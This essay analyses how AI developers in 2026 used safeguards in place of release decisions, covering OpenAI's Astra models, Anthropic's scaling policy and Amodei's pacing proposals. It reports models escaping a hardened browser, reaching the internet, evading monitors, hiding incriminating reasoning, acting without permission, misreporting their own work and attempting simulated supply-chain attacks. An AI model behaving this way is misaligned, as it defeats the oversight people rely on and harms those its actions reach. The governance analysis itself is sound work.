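A company has good reason to turn off filters when measuring a model's full capabilities, but it has little reason to turn off a monitor that only observes and alerts people, since that doesn't affect the model's score. With the filters off, safety depends more on the remaining layers, so the company should first establish that those layers are enough.

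In August 2026 OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on its employees' use of frontier models and on its main training runs. It considered these the riskiest work, but the danger turned out to be in a test. OpenAI has since paused some of its training and widened its monitoring. The wider monitoring is sensible, because a company that monitors all its work doesn't have to guess which work is dangerous.

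David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, argues more broadly that AI laboratories have far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear power or aviation. OpenAI concedes at least part of this in its September post on safety cases, and blames the new and complex behaviour that appears at each level of capability. This excuses only some of the gap, because OpenAI could have told the people handling an alert what another team had seen in May without understanding neural networks any better.

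Chan and Manning complain that safeguards are missing. Robinson complains that there are too few and that laboratories are not rigorous enough about them. They are all asking for more real layers, which is not an objection to defence in depth.

Some of OpenAI's proposals would help with this. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the September post, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. Those in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. The automatic pause would not have stopped the tests in June, when staff answered and decided to carry on.

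The reviewers IT之家 lists, who are the research leaders, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all work for OpenAI. Their vetoes may improve its decisions, but they don't let anyone outside the company check a layer. METR has called for independent investigations after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these should establish which safeguards were active at the time and whether the developer's planned repairs would deal with the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner through a narrower one.

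## When adding a safeguard takes the place of a decision

Suppose the billing company has measured its layers honestly and found that a destructive command gets past all of them once in 18,000 tasks. At 20,000 tasks a month, that means about one damaged set of records a month. Someone still has to decide whether this is acceptable. Another layer might lower the rate, but the company would then have to make the same decision about the lower rate.

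AI developers face at least four decisions that no layer can make for them:

1. How much risk is acceptable, given that other people will bear much of it?
2. Should the company train or release the system at all?
3. What result would make it stop?
4. Who has the authority to stop it?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, specifies who decides whether to release a model but not how much risk is acceptable. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but the framework gives no probability that would count as sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones or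 different conditions of release. Abandoning the model isn't among these options. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

OpenAI is more definite about what would stop the work. If a model reaches Critical, the highest danger level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The halt therefore ends once OpenAI has settled on safeguards it considers good enough.

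### Why a safeguard is the easier choice

A company can announce a new monitor and publish figures on how well it works. Hardly anyone will object, because the researchers keep their project, the investors keep their product, and the critics get something they asked for. Cancelling a model disappoints most of these people, and nobody can point to a disaster that the cancellation prevented.

Sagan saw similar pressure behind the calls for more guards at nuclear sites. He wrote that leaders have to act after a disaster, if only to be seen doing something. When the causes are uncertain, the right response is uncertain too, and the simplest option is the most tempting.

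OpenAI's stated principle is "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." Someone who follows this principle always knows to add an intervention after a failure, but needs another rule to decide when the whole stack is too weak for the system it contains.

Still, safeguards can be expensive, and a company that pays for them is doing more than trying to look careful. Adding one may also be the right decision. If the billing company has agreed to tolerate one damaged set of records a month and is getting three, it needs a better filter. The danger is that it will keep buying filters because nobody wants to say how many damaged sets it will tolerate.

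### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards when its models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

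A respectable argument for the change is that the world may be no safer if Anthropic stops and a less careful developer takes its place. A company that has concluded this should withdraw its promise openly, before it would have to break it.

OpenAI had given itself a similar exception in 2025. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that lowering the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

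The argument against the change is that the old pledge specified what would stop the work. A promise to pause matters most when the company would lose the most by pausing, which is when a competitor is close behind. Under Version 3.0, the promise no longer binds Anthropic in that situation. The company can keep adding safeguards and reporting on them, but outsiders have lost a commitment they could have held it to.

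### OpenAI releases a Critical model

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, its next model, had Critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra did. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In one test it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

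In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for a Critical model, and it expected to update its framework before it had such a model. Its posts of 1 and 3 September describe Astra's safeguards at length but don't mention an update. In the first post, OpenAI announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so the formal duty to halt ended as soon as it began, although OpenAI had already delayed parts of the work by then.

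OpenAI's case for the release rests on two sets of layers. The first guards against malicious users through trained refusals, filters, and later detection of abuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The second set, alignment and monitoring, guards against a model that acts on its own. OpenAI gave both models some of the hardest tasks from the Hugging Face tests and left tempting targets nearby. Astra never went after the targets, while Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests.

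On the favourable reading, the safeguards made a responsible decision possible. If OpenAI couldn't restrict the cyber functions, it would have to release everything or nothing. By restricting them, it could give defenders an early chance to find and repair flaws while other customers used the model for ordinary work. OpenAI also disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, a finding that didn't help its case. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to try.

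On the less favourable reading, OpenAI spent August working out which safeguards to put around Astra and never publicly asked whether it should release a model like this at all. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was pausing parts of the work but would eventually release the model, three weeks before it finished assessing how dangerous Astra was. The remaining tests could still change the release date and the safeguards, but it is unclear whether any result could have changed the decision to release.

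The test figures don't settle how much risk is acceptable either. If each attempt to get past Astra's refusals had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The filters would then have to stop the request. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may behave better, but it could also have received fewer flags because its reasoning reveals less.

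The tests with tempting targets are better evidence of good behaviour, because they depend on what the model did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which spread through software that other people install. These attacks took place only in simulations. The favourable reading is therefore more convincing for misuse than for a model that acts on its own, since limiting what customers can ask for does little about what the model does unasked.

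### Two pauses and a withheld model

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It used the time to strengthen isolation, extend monitoring and raise its alignment standards. Some larger training runs for later versions of Astra stayed on hold longer. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that OpenAI hadn't said when its largest run would resume. That run resumed on 28 August, after the company put new safety and security requirements in place.

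The pause was real, and OpenAI made restarting conditional on meeting certain requirements. But the company wrote those requirements and judged for itself that it had met them. It paused in order to install better safeguards, so it may never have reconsidered whether to continue.

The September pause came after a model got onto the internet through a DNS mistake. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The staff may have had good reasons for taking about ten times as long as the monitor, such as finding out what the model had done. But if they took that long because they were unsure who could stop the run, a second monitor wouldn't have shortened the delay.

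The 11-day halt that followed was a much greater sacrifice for the company than switching on another monitor would have been. It hardly seems like an easy way out, although the company again meant to continue once it had better precautions.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company refusing to use safeguards as a substitute for a decision. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, but shelved it in late September. In tests the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who describes a trade-off and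 says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting on its work.

OpenAI could have added a monitor for unauthorised actions and released the model anyway, but it chose to have no new product in October. A sceptic could reply that a company with no interest in safety might have made the same choice, because an assistant that misreports its own work is also a bad product. Holding back 6.1 also cost OpenAI less than holding back Astra would have, because it still had Astra to sell. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model.

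### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that spending more on safeguards is no longer enough. He wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason is that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, which makes progress faster and harder to control. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

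Amodei had thought it made little sense to slow down in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
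3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators are a safeguard. The limits on progress come in the later steps, which depend on other people.

Amodei's defence is that nobody can verify a promise to slow down without someone inside the company. That is true, but the evaluators also need some way to make the company act on what they find. In Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testing could become "a checkbox exercise" unless companies must fix the problems and someone is clearly responsible for doing so.

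Anthropic went further on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. It also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic therefore delayed a training run even after dropping its pledge to pause, which is evidence against the harshest reading of version 3.0.

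For the law, Amodei recommended a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. Häggström thinks the driver has to stop, and that Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85 km/h.

Häggström supposes that getting from the start of rapid self-improvement to a much higher level of capability will take six more generations of Claude models. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months, which is at least close to the year or two that Amodei wanted. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

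In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it is impossible to build AI safely. This is a weak stopping condition because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe and includes no test. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong.

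### Does it help to pause alone?

Amodei's plan relies on coordination partly because a company that pauses alone may achieve little. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 9.6%. If one developer pauses and the others carry on as before, it falls to 7.8%. But if the others rush to win the paused company's customers and their individual risks rise to 2.5%, it returns to 9.6%. If one rival responds by pausing too, and the other three stay at 2%, it falls to 5.9%.

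The disagreement is therefore largely about how rivals respond, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that just before OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. A month later, Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, backed Amodei's call. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

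Governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, doubts that the companies will do much voluntarily, because the market rewards risk-taking and a competitor might not slow down with them.

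Even so, a company that pauses can repair its own systems whatever its rivals do, as Anthropic's 18,000 fixes suggest. The argument about rivals is also easy to abuse, because every company can use it at once and wait for the others. A developer that believes the argument could still make a decision, even if its conditions were never met, by stating which rivals would have to stop, and for how long, before it would stop too.

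### Four signs of avoidance

These cases suggest four practical signs that a safeguard is standing in for a decision. The signs are this reference's own.

- **No stated result would halt the work.** The company describes its tests but never the score at which it would stop.
- **The threshold moves when a model reaches it.** New evidence can justify a change. It is more suspicious if the company makes the change after seeing the result, and in the direction that lets it continue.
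- **A new layer comes in place of an answer.** When someone asks whether the company should release a system, it describes the monitor.
- **The postponed decision has no date or owner.** Nobody in particular has to return to it.

| Sign | Astra release | Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No result would halt the work | Partly present. OpenAI's rules required a halt, but only until it had settled on safeguards, and by 10 August it was saying that it would release the model eventually. | Absent. Test results stopped the release, although the news reports give no pass mark. |
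| The threshold moves | Absent for capability, since the definition of Critical matches that of 2025. Unclear for safeguards, because OpenAI had no Critical standard in 2025. | Absent. The model fell short of the bar, and OpenAI held it back. |
| A layer replaces an answer | Partly present. OpenAI did judge the remaining risk low enough, but it mostly described the layers. | Absent. OpenAI didn't offer a new safeguard as a reason to go ahead. |
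| No date or owner | Mostly absent. OpenAI's leadership owned the decision, though wider access to the cyber functions had no date. | Partly present. The September reports give no new date or condition for release. |

OpenAI made a good decision when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authorisation. The earlier Astra release is more doubtful, mainly because OpenAI never said publicly what would have made it withhold that model. The later decision counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, since it suggests the company might also have withheld the earlier model for exceeding its authorisation. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have done so for excessive cyber capability.

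### What the record cannot show about motive

The four signs concern how a company decides, and a company could pass them all for selfish reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. A pause might reassure investors worried about an accident, and a release might impress those worried about growth, so a company that cared mostly about its share price could choose either.

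Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. It accepts that something was probably delayed, because the company had already mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so it is unclear how investors viewed the delay.

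Better evidence would come from inside the companies, including the release dates they first planned, the results they agreed in advance would stop a release, and the objections they overruled. Some of it should exist, because OpenAI's framework requires the company to record the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the group's recommendations. Evaluators with employee-level access could request one too, but thezvi reports that the companies, which have trade secrets to protect, have so far given evaluators less access than promised.
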